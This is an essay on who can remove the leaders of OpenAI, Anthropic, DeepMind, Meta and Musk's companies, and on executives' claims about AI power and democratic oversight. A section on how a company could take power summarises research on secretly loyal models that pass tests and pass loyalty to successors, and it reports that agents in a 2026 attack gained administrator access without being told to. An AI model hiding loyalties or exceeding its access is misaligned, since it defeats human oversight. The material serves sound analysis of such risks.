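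| Axios Harris, in Axios | February 13–March 3, 2026; 18,523 Americans, each rating two companies they know | Ratings on six aspects of reputation | OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024 |

The percentages in the first two rows are not comparable, because Verasight let people answer that they were neither favorable nor unfavorable and the January poll did not. They therefore can't show whether Altman became less popular between January and April, or whether the New Yorker article affected his popularity. Both polls do show that a great many Americans have no opinion of him. By contrast, only 18% in the January poll had no opinion of Zuckerberg, and 49% viewed him unfavorably.

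None of these polls can isolate the effect of the 2023 crisis or the restructurings, because none asked about either. People who have never heard of Altman are also unlikely to have followed a dispute over his board. In the CNBC poll, at least 65% of young adults distrusted each leader on the list, which suggests that the distrust has causes beyond OpenAI's conduct. Politics may be one, since the partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and other companies that had no such crisis. Axios connects the wider gap to the change of president and to advances in AI.

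A survey that asked the same question just before and just after November 2023 would be better evidence. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on daily tracking of whether people trust AI brands to "do the right thing", and a sharp drop over those five days would be hard to attribute to anything else. A trend line would not be enough to show the effect of the restructurings, because they took more than a year and much else happened in that time. Researchers could instead give a random half of their respondents a short, neutral account of the changes and then ask everyone how far they trust OpenAI. The difference between the two groups would show how learning about the restructurings affects trust, though many respondents would never read such an account outside a survey.

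## Who can remove the leaders of the other companies

Among OpenAI's rivals, only Anthropic has tried to give people with no money at stake the power to replace its leaders. OpenAI's nonprofit board proved unable to do this in 2023. Hassabis works for a parent company that can dismiss him. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX hold most of the votes, so nobody can dismiss either man without his consent.

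### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter to add a class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust holds, and tried to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. Class T now consists of a single share. The share has no economic value and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the Trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

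Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. By October 2026 the Trust had four members and an empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

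The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Like the OpenAI Foundation, they have to work through the directors they choose.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a fairly modest claim for the Trust. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and recalls the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. He argues that AI companies need more separation of power than private companies usually have, offers the Trust as one example, and wants the industry to look for mechanisms "that go further". Unlike Altman in 2023, he does not reassure readers by saying that somebody can fire him. He also leaves out the voting power of Anthropic's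 founders, which matters more now that the company has sold shares to the public.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading the next day. The company itself sold about 956 million shares (Anthropic, 2026) for roughly $79 billion before expenses.

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Anthropic's seven co-founders now control all three seats through a new Class F share, held by a company they own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this share 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares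 Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Ordinary super-voting shares lose some of their voting power when a company issues new stock or the founder sells, but Anthropic's Class F shares do not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven co-founders therefore own roughly 10% of Anthropic together. If all seven keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

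No founder controls the Class F share alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amodei and his sister need at least two of the other five founders for a majority, so his colleagues could in principle vote him off the board, a risk Musk does not face at SpaceX.

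Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An outsider who won one year's election would gain only some of the seats. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's influence should grow as the founders leave.

### Could the Trust dismiss Amodei?

If the trustees learned that Amodei had hidden an alarming test result from the board and wanted to dismiss him, they would need four of the seven directors to vote for it. The Trust elects four directors, so in principle those directors could dismiss him.

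The Trust has less control over one of those four seats, held by the "designated" director. When the Trust fills that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The founders elect three directors and the Trust can freely choose three, so in a dispute between them the employees could decide who holds the seventh seat.

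Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, which can help challenge the Trust's choices. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors on that committee. It exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust chooses most of its board, so she can serve.

The employee vote formalizes what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff overruled the board by threatening to quit. One argument for it is that a board that provoked mass resignations would probably have to back down anyway, and a vote would at least give the directors a reason to explain themselves to employees first. Arguably, five trustees whom nobody outside the Trust elected should also face some check. But Anthropic's employees may well own stock that a popular chief executive is making more valuable, which was one of the problems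 there in 2023.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, with the employees, they can overrule the Trust. This seems right if the dispute is over the designated seat. But if all four of the Trust's directors already agree that Amodei should be removed, they can outvote the founders' three directors without the employees' agreement.

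In practice, the Trust had only three of its four directors for much of 2026. Jay Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October. That left three directors on each side, and a tied vote does not dismiss anyone. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, but they went at least five months without the majority that is supposed to give them power.

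### Changing the Trust

It is also hard to establish who can change the Trust's powers. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend them without the trustees' consent. They described this as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that stockholders might use this power to override the trustees.

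In early October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, under which the Trust's special share can be converted into common stock only with the Trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. After the prospectus came out, Stokel-Walker wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties.

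If the 2023 override still exists and votes on it are counted as in ordinary shareholder business, no supermajority is possible without the founders' new Class F share. That would protect the Trust from outside investors. But if the threshold were two-thirds, for example, the founders would need only another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of everyone else's votes, to rewrite the Trust.

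### An untested check

The Trust has elected directors but has never publicly tried to remove one or replace Amodei. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Amodei thanks Shah and Fontaine for comments on drafts of the essay in which he praises the Trust. This isn't improper, and trustees should know what the chief executive thinks, but it suggests a friendly relationship. To notice what Altman wasn't telling them, OpenAI's outside directors would have needed much more distance from him than that.

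Frazier had also seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's executives must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were two directors elected by the Trust. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer on this point, because its safety committee has a written power to halt a release.

Money could also discourage the trustees. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, which holds mostly non-voting stock, can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google has no formal say over who runs Anthropic, but a director thinking of dismissing a successful chief executive would have to consider what would happen to that funding if customers left.

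The Trust's designers called it a "modest experiment", which is still fair. It is a stronger check than anything at Meta or SpaceX, although its power to elect a majority of the board is more limited than it sounds.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee it, and Google agreed. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met in 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk among its members. Within months he had helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, and Google let the board lapse.

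DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI, a view close to OpenAI's founding claim, so one proposal would have given DeepMind the kind of legal structure nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that Hassabis had told his staff in April.

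DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google already owned the company and paid for its research, and in 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's did two years after the talks ended, but they would have needed someone else to pay for their computers.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained influence over Google's AI but gave up any realistic prospect of independence from the company. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. He may sincerely have changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, but the restriction he had once demanded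 from Google offered no protection once neither he nor Google wanted to keep it.

Since then, Hassabis has mostly argued for oversight from outside the industry, including an international body to monitor dangerous projects. This fits his experience, since the internal arrangements he negotiated did not last.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can replace Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 through super-voting shares, so together they can choose the board. DeepMind removed another of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman, from his post in 2019, when it put him on leave after complaints about his management style, for which he later apologized. He moved to a job at Google.

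Hassabis is therefore much easier to dismiss than Amodei, but this does little to spread control of AGI, because the decision still rests with one corporation and ultimately with two of its shareholders.

### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Meta has the same ten-to-one voting structure as SpaceX. Suppose a founder holds 13 of every 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 87 shares have one vote each. The founder then has 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%.

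In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 13.5% of Meta's shares and 61% of its votes. Meta's directors have the legal power to dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors had with Sam Altman, but he can replace all of them at the next election. Outside shareholders have repeatedly voted for equal voting rights, sometimes by large majorities, but the proposals have failed each time because he voted against them.

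Issuing new shares reduces the founder's voting power, but slowly. In the example, the other shareholders would need 43 more votes to match the founder, so the company would have to issue 43 new one-vote shares for every 100 shares it already had. Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale in October 2026 to pay for its AI expansion, according to a KSL headline. A sale of that size would end such a founder's majority only if the company were worth about $220 billion or less, a small fraction of Meta's actual value.

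In a recording of a 2019 staff meeting that The Verge published, Zuckerberg said that without voting control "there were several points where I would've been fired". He gave the example of Yahoo's 2006 offer to buy Facebook, when he thought that without control he would have lost his job and the company would have been sold. Shareholders who have kept their shares since then have benefited from his keeping the company independent.

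This is a good argument about returns, but it also shows why Zuckerberg's control matters for AGI. If he decides to train a more dangerous model and his directors object, his votes protect him in the same way. He has publicly responded to fears of concentrated AI by releasing open models, but he has not offered to limit his own votes.

### Musk and the "robot army"

Musk has never had a majority of the votes at Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He wanted "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", and said he would otherwise prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla.

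He returned to the subject on a call with investors in October 2025. Tesla was developing humanoid robots, and his main concern was that if he built an "enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" by shareholders. He said he wanted strong influence over the robots, but not control. Two weeks later, more than 75% of the votes cast were for a pay plan that could eventually raise his stake to about a quarter of Tesla if the company met very ambitious targets.

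Musk's worry about losing control of Tesla has some basis. The board of the company that became PayPal dismissed him as chief executive in 2000, so he knows founders can lose their companies. Tesla's shareholders could also replace him with someone more reckless, or more willing to sell robots to whoever paid most.

OpenAI was founded on the argument that nobody could rely on the good intentions of whoever controlled AGI. Musk applies this doubt to whoever might replace him at Tesla, but not to himself. He did much the same in 2017, when he distrusted DeepMind and sought majority control of OpenAI.

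SpaceX, which houses Musk's frontier AI models, also fails the standard he set for Tesla. He is projected to hold 82% of the votes at SpaceX, so other shareholders could not overturn him. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. Musk has not explained why he needs more than three times as large a share of the votes to oversee the Grok models as the 25% he considered enough to keep a robot army safe at Tesla.

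The US Securities and Exchange Commission has had more success against Elon Musk than any shareholder. In 2018 it accused him of misleading investors about a plan to take Tesla private. He settled by paying a fine and giving up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years, but he stayed on as chief executive.

| Leader and company | Who has the formal power to remove him | Practical obstacles | Has anyone used it? |
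|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | A majority of the board; the Trust elects four of seven directors | A seat the Trust left empty for months; a possible employee vote on one director; the founders' three seats | No |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board; Page and Brin control the board if they vote together | Researchers might follow him out | Not against him; DeepMind put Suleyman on leave in 2019 |
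| Zuckerberg, Meta | The board | He can replace the directors with his own votes | No |
| Musk, SpaceX | Holders of Class B shares | He holds most of them | No |
| Musk, Tesla | The board; shareholders can replace directors | Most shareholders support him, and much of Tesla's value may depend on him | No; a regulator's settlement cost him the chairmanship in 2018 |

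## Executives who call their own companies a danger

Musk said he feared that Tesla shareholders might oust him and somebody else would get his robots. Amodei, by contrast, has warned about companies like his own. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize or abuse power and put AI companies fourth. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward to say" as the chief executive of one.

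Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Whoever commands them could run swarms of armed drones, read everyone's communications, or tailor propaganda to each citizen over years. He worries most about actors who have the best access to AI, already hold the most political power, or have a history of repression.

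| Rank | Actor | Why Amodei fears it | What limits the danger, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | China is second only to the US in AI, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state | China is years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that protect its own citizens | Those safeguards, though some are eroding |
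| 3 | Non-democratic states with large datacenters | They could seize the datacenters and run frontier models in them | They do not develop frontier models themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | They have the datacenters, the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do is illegal or would look very suspicious |

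His reason for placing companies last is sensible but incomplete. A government can legally raise an army, whereas police would soon question a software company that started buying armed drones. But companies have better access to AI than anyone else on the list, and most governments can run a frontier model only with a company's help.

One of Amodei's arguments about China also applies to companies. He fears a runaway lead, because each generation of AI can help design the next, and he wants to prevent any authoritarian country from gaining that lead first. But he writes that this process has already started at Anthropic, and that AI there may be only a year or two from building its successor by itself. If he is right, a company will have the runaway lead before any government does.

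Amodei also ranks the actors separately, although a president with an army and an executive with the best models could do more together than either could alone. He partly allows for this when he says the companies' connection to government "must have limits and boundaries". When he argued in June that neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of AI, he no longer ranked them.

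### Three things a company could forswear

Amodei thinks that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He suggested in January that they might publicly commit, perhaps in their governing documents, to avoid actions such as privately building or stockpiling military hardware, letting single individuals use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways", and using AI products as propaganda to turn public opinion in the company's favor.

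Amodei wrote only that there "may" be value in such commitments, and did not make them for Anthropic in that passage. Anthropic's published list of voluntary commitments includes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. That policy manages catastrophic risks from models and was not written to stop executives from misusing them. At OpenAI, Altman (2026) set out a more general aim in *Our principles* in April, which was to resist the possibility that AI could "consolidate power in the hands of the few", as Euronews (2026) reported. That aim is broad enough to cover all three of Amodei's examples, but too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI had broken it. Neither text formally adopts the three pledges.

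The pledges would also burden some companies much more than others. Anthropic sells software, so it would lose almost nothing by renouncing military hardware. Musk's companies build rockets and humanoid robots, and he would have to say which of these counted as military hardware.

The pledge about computing power would restrain an individual executive the most, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. If a company could run a million copies of its best model, each at ten times human speed, an executive who quietly took 1% of them would have 10,000 copies doing the work of 100,000 very capable people. The missing 1% might look like ordinary waste. To keep this pledge, a company would need records of who ran what, and someone outside the executive's control would have to read them.

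OpenAI loosened one of its checks on propaganda in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. Instead, it would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used the models. Those terms bind customers, so they would not stop OpenAI from adjusting how its own chatbot answered questions about, say, a bill to regulate OpenAI. Researchers could catch a crude slant by asking the chatbot about many companies and bills, but they would have trouble finding one that varied from user to user.

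A written pledge may not be enough. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on an OpenAI staff blog, begins with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they could not, and wanted to give each branch of government the means to resist the others. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a safety committee or trustees who could see the computing records and cut off an executive's access.

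### What Amodei and Altman say about their own power

In November 2025 Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of people at a handful of companies were making the decisions about AI. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said this discomfort was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

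In February 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he saw "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading AI companies. He said power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In September he was still uneasy about private companies building AI (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*).

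Luck surely helped determine who gained power, but it is harder to believe that power became concentrated by accident. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, under which models improve predictably as developers spend more on computing power. If better models always cost more, only a few companies will be able to afford the best ones. Brockman and Sutskever were already worrying about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes because somebody designed a share that gives it to them.

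In an April 2026 blog post after an attack on his house, Altman compared the struggle over AGI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts most people who touch it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that this dynamic "makes people do crazy things". The ring stood for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not for AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely and keeping democratic systems in charge. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power".

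This is an accurate description of what went wrong among OpenAI's founders, and Altman includes himself, calling himself "a flawed person". But he treats the danger as a state of mind, which implies that people can escape the ring by not wanting it. Somebody who sincerely didn't want to control AGI could still end up controlling it. "Not to have all the power" is also an easy standard to meet, because no one has ever had all of it.

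Altman's plan for sharing power depends mostly on giving people access to AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that he presents a choice between power held by a few companies and power spread among the people, and leaves out a third option, many competing providers. If everybody used AGI from one company, that company would still decide what the next version could do and who could have it.

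In August Altman added an argument about how a few people might come to control AI. He told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about AI escaping human control, but he thought some people were so frightened of this, and felt such a need to protect the world, that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, interpreted this as a veiled reference to Amodei.

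Altman's argument has some force, because frightened people often accept emergency powers and governments can be slow to give them back. The US government had already restricted frontier models that summer out of fear of cyberattacks. Amodei partly agrees, since he warns against extreme measures in his January essay and says that regulations often backfire. But Altman's argument leaves out that if governments do nothing, a few companies, including OpenAI, would still control the best models, because training them would still be enormously expensive. Some safety rules also take power away from companies and their chief executives, for example by letting an independent tester block a release.

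Altman and Amodei both say they want power to be shared, while building companies that have a great deal of it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay its author decided to write after a discussion with Altman, raises a difficulty for both of them. Violent revolutions often produce authoritarian regimes, whatever the revolutionaries promised, and a company that concentrates power now to distribute it later might disappoint people in the same way. The essay therefore calls for distribution to be built into how developers make and release AI from the start.

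### How a company could take power

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse. Amodei makes this point about autocrats, who need people to carry out their orders, but it also applies to companies. OpenAI's employees brought back their chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and they could use the same threat against him. If AI models did most of the research, he could let them leave.

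In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They worried about three things:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or an executive could replace soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that obey only that person, so that nobody is left to refuse an order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could train models to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. An army might test such a model, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of its drones. Models that help to train their successors could also pass the loyalty on.
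- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders could keep for themselves a model that was far better than any person at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

Exclusive access needs the least plotting, because companies already use new models internally before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. The paper predicts that companies will do more of this, because the most valuable use of a very capable model is AI research, and selling the model helps rivals catch up. Outsiders might then never see the best models.

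*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how a group that is further along the same growth curve could widen its lead. Suppose a company's capability doubles in twelve months, again in the next six, and again in the next three. A company with a year's lead starts out twice as capable as its rival. Nine months later it has doubled twice more, while the rival has not finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than four times as capable. If capability instead doubled every twelve months, the leader would stay twice as capable. The example assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's methods, though rivals often can.

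Even so, a company with a secret lead would not control an army, though it could get around this by becoming indispensable to a government that does. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) examines how a state might lose control of its forces by depending on AI providers. Governments that fear coups have long divided their forces between rival commanders. The obvious modern equivalent is to buy AI from more than one company, but this helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control.

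Suppose a defense ministry has two ways to replace a supplier that stops obeying it. It can switch to another company's model, or it can run an older model on its own servers. If the other company's model runs in the first supplier's datacenters, and the ministry's servers need software keys from the first supplier, then that supplier can block both options. Mathematicians call a group that can block at least one step on every path a hitting set, and here the hitting set has only one member. The ministry would be safer if the smallest hitting set contained several companies that were unlikely to conspire.

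Companies can also gain great power without breaking the law. Amodei fears that wealth could become so concentrated that a small group controls government policy, while ordinary people lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, a share that would be $600 billion today, and that Musk already had about $700 billion in January. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation to suit itself.

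An outright coup by an AI company still seems unlikely in the near future. Its leaders would have to deceive their own engineers, rivals and several governments at once, and trust the AI completely, since few people would be left to check it. But it would be unwise to rely on companies to notice the early stages. According to Not For Private Gain, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems without being told to. An insider who knew where the monitoring was weak could presumably do this more easily.

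Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules for who may use an internal model and for what, create a board to oversee that use, and tell selected government agencies what the model can do. These steps would make Amodei's pledge about computing power more concrete.

### What an admission is worth

An executive who calls his own company dangerous may be making an honest admission that hurts him. He may also be trying to win trust, since people tend to believe someone who speaks against his own interest, or he may want rules that his company can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot.

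Amodei's answer of "no one" to Cooper's question is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere executive is more likely to give it than a calculating one. A calculating executive might give it too, because everyone watching already knew that Amodei had not been elected. Suppose a listener at first thinks Amodei is equally likely to be either. If nine in ten sincere executives and six in ten calculating ones would have answered "no one", his answer should raise the listener's estimate of his sincerity only from 50% to 60%.

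"Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest," Amodei told Kamath, adding that it was not an effective marketing strategy. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion at the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, and Rogelberg put it at $380 billion three months later. Amodei wrote in January that it had risen more than sixfold during a year in which Anthropic spoke up for regulation and export controls. About 80% of the company's revenue comes from businesses, and he told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic may have grown only because its models were good, and Amodei could be sincere even if his warnings helped the business. But the warnings have not visibly hurt the company, so they are weak evidence of self-sacrifice.

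The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* suggests in its title that the warnings are a kind of boast. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw them as part of a commercial plan. After Anthropic reported that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, he wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was releasing open models. A warning can be true even when it benefits the person giving it, so the motive doesn't settle whether anyone should act on it.

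How executives act when their interests conflict with their warnings is better evidence of their sincerity than what they say. If Amodei is sincere, he should sometimes lose customers over his principles, support rules that would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, and give up power he could have kept. An executive who only wanted trust would avoid all three. One who wanted favorable rules might accept strict regulation, but would resist any version that was lenient on small companies or gave outsiders power over his own company.

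Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which put it in conflict with a very powerful customer and is hard to explain as marketing. In February it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation. But the donation was about 0.005% of Anthropic's valuation, and the group opposes political groups that OpenAI's investors support. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, so it would spare most start-ups, which counts against LeCun's theory.

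The evidence on giving up power is less favorable. Amodei wrote in January that the leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He and his co-founders have pledged most of their wealth, but ten months later they took Anthropic public with shares that keep most of the votes in their hands. They may have wanted to protect the company's mission from investors who care only about profit, but they could have given those votes to the Trust.

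Altman has said less about OpenAI being a danger than about not wanting power, so the test is whether he accepts limits on his power. His refusal to give Musk lasting control counts in his favor, though it also served his own ambitions. Asking for a Foundation board independent enough to overrule him would be much stronger evidence that he doesn't want power.

### Would a sincere speaker stop?

Critics often ask why anyone who believed these warnings would keep building AI. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with its stock-market listing and the breakneck pace of the technology.

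Continuing to build AI does not prove that Amodei is insincere about its dangers. People who want higher taxes rarely send the government extra money, because one person's payment changes little and others would still pay nothing extra. Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable". If he believes that, he may think that Anthropic would leave the field to less careful companies if it withdrew, and he could be wrong about this without being dishonest.

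He is right if Anthropic's staying reduces the danger, through its research, its example and its influence on policy, by more than its competition increases it. Nobody can judge this with confidence, and Anthropic's leaders are poorly placed to try, since they become very rich if the answer is yes. Amodei has admitted to "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to Rogelberg. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that same month, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

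The argument also justifies less than executives may want. A company that stopped training frontier models would lose its influence over how others build them, which can explain why Anthropic trains them. But a company can compete well without a private arsenal, secret use of its computers by one person, or propaganda on its own behalf, so the argument cannot explain a failure to adopt the three pledges.

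A sincere executive who thinks stopping alone is futile could still say what would make him stop together with others. Amodei wrote in January that "much more significant action" might eventually be warranted, given stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Rivals and governments could more easily hold him to this if he named the test results that would count as such evidence and let someone outside Anthropic decide when a model had produced them.

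## What executives mean by democratic oversight

Executives often call for democratic control from outside their companies, but they use "democratic" in four ways, any of which can hold without the others. They may mean that elected governments should set binding rules for AI companies, that the public should help write the rules a model follows, that many people should get to use AI, or that democratic countries should stay ahead of autocracies.

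| Meaning | A case in which it holds alone |
|---|---|
| Binding rules | A small democracy with no AI companies of its own passes a strict law that keeps advanced models off its market |
| Public input | A company in an autocracy asks citizens how its model should behave, then sells the model to only a few firms |
| Wide access | A billion people use a chatbot made in an autocracy, and its developer sets every rule alone |
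| Democratic lead | A democracy's army secretly has the world's best model, and no law limits what it does with it |

Only binding rules let someone outside a company overrule its chief executive. The other three may be worth having, but a chief executive could grant them all and still make every important decision.

### Altman at the G7

On June 17, 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, held a working lunch with the heads of several AI companies. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said technologists knew a lot about AI but had no "special wisdom about humanity", so the citizens of the free world should make the rules. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he later said no single lab should be making the decisions.

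Altman was asking for binding rules, but fifteen days earlier his company had proposed a US law under which the government could not stop a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI would recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

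If CAISI found that a new model could help amateurs make a dangerous virus, OpenAI would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could then release the model. Bad publicity and the fear of lawsuits might stop the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that OpenAI had reduced liability for severe harms to a single principle, even though the other obligations would depend on liability for their consequences.

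In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for stronger oversight, through an agency that would license powerful models and could revoke those licenses. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's reason for caution is sensible. CAISI still needs money, staff and legal authority, and an agency that doesn't understand what it is testing could block good models and approve bad ones. These are reasons to delay giving CAISI a veto, but OpenAI didn't say at what point CAISI should get one.

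The leaders at the lunch also had very unequal power over Altman. He told them OpenAI would obey US law while recognizing the sovereignty of the other democracies. That same month, the Trump administration temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. French voters elect their president, but they have no say over the officials in Washington who decide which models France can use.

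### Three proposed regulators

By the middle of July, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had each proposed a new body modeled on an existing one.

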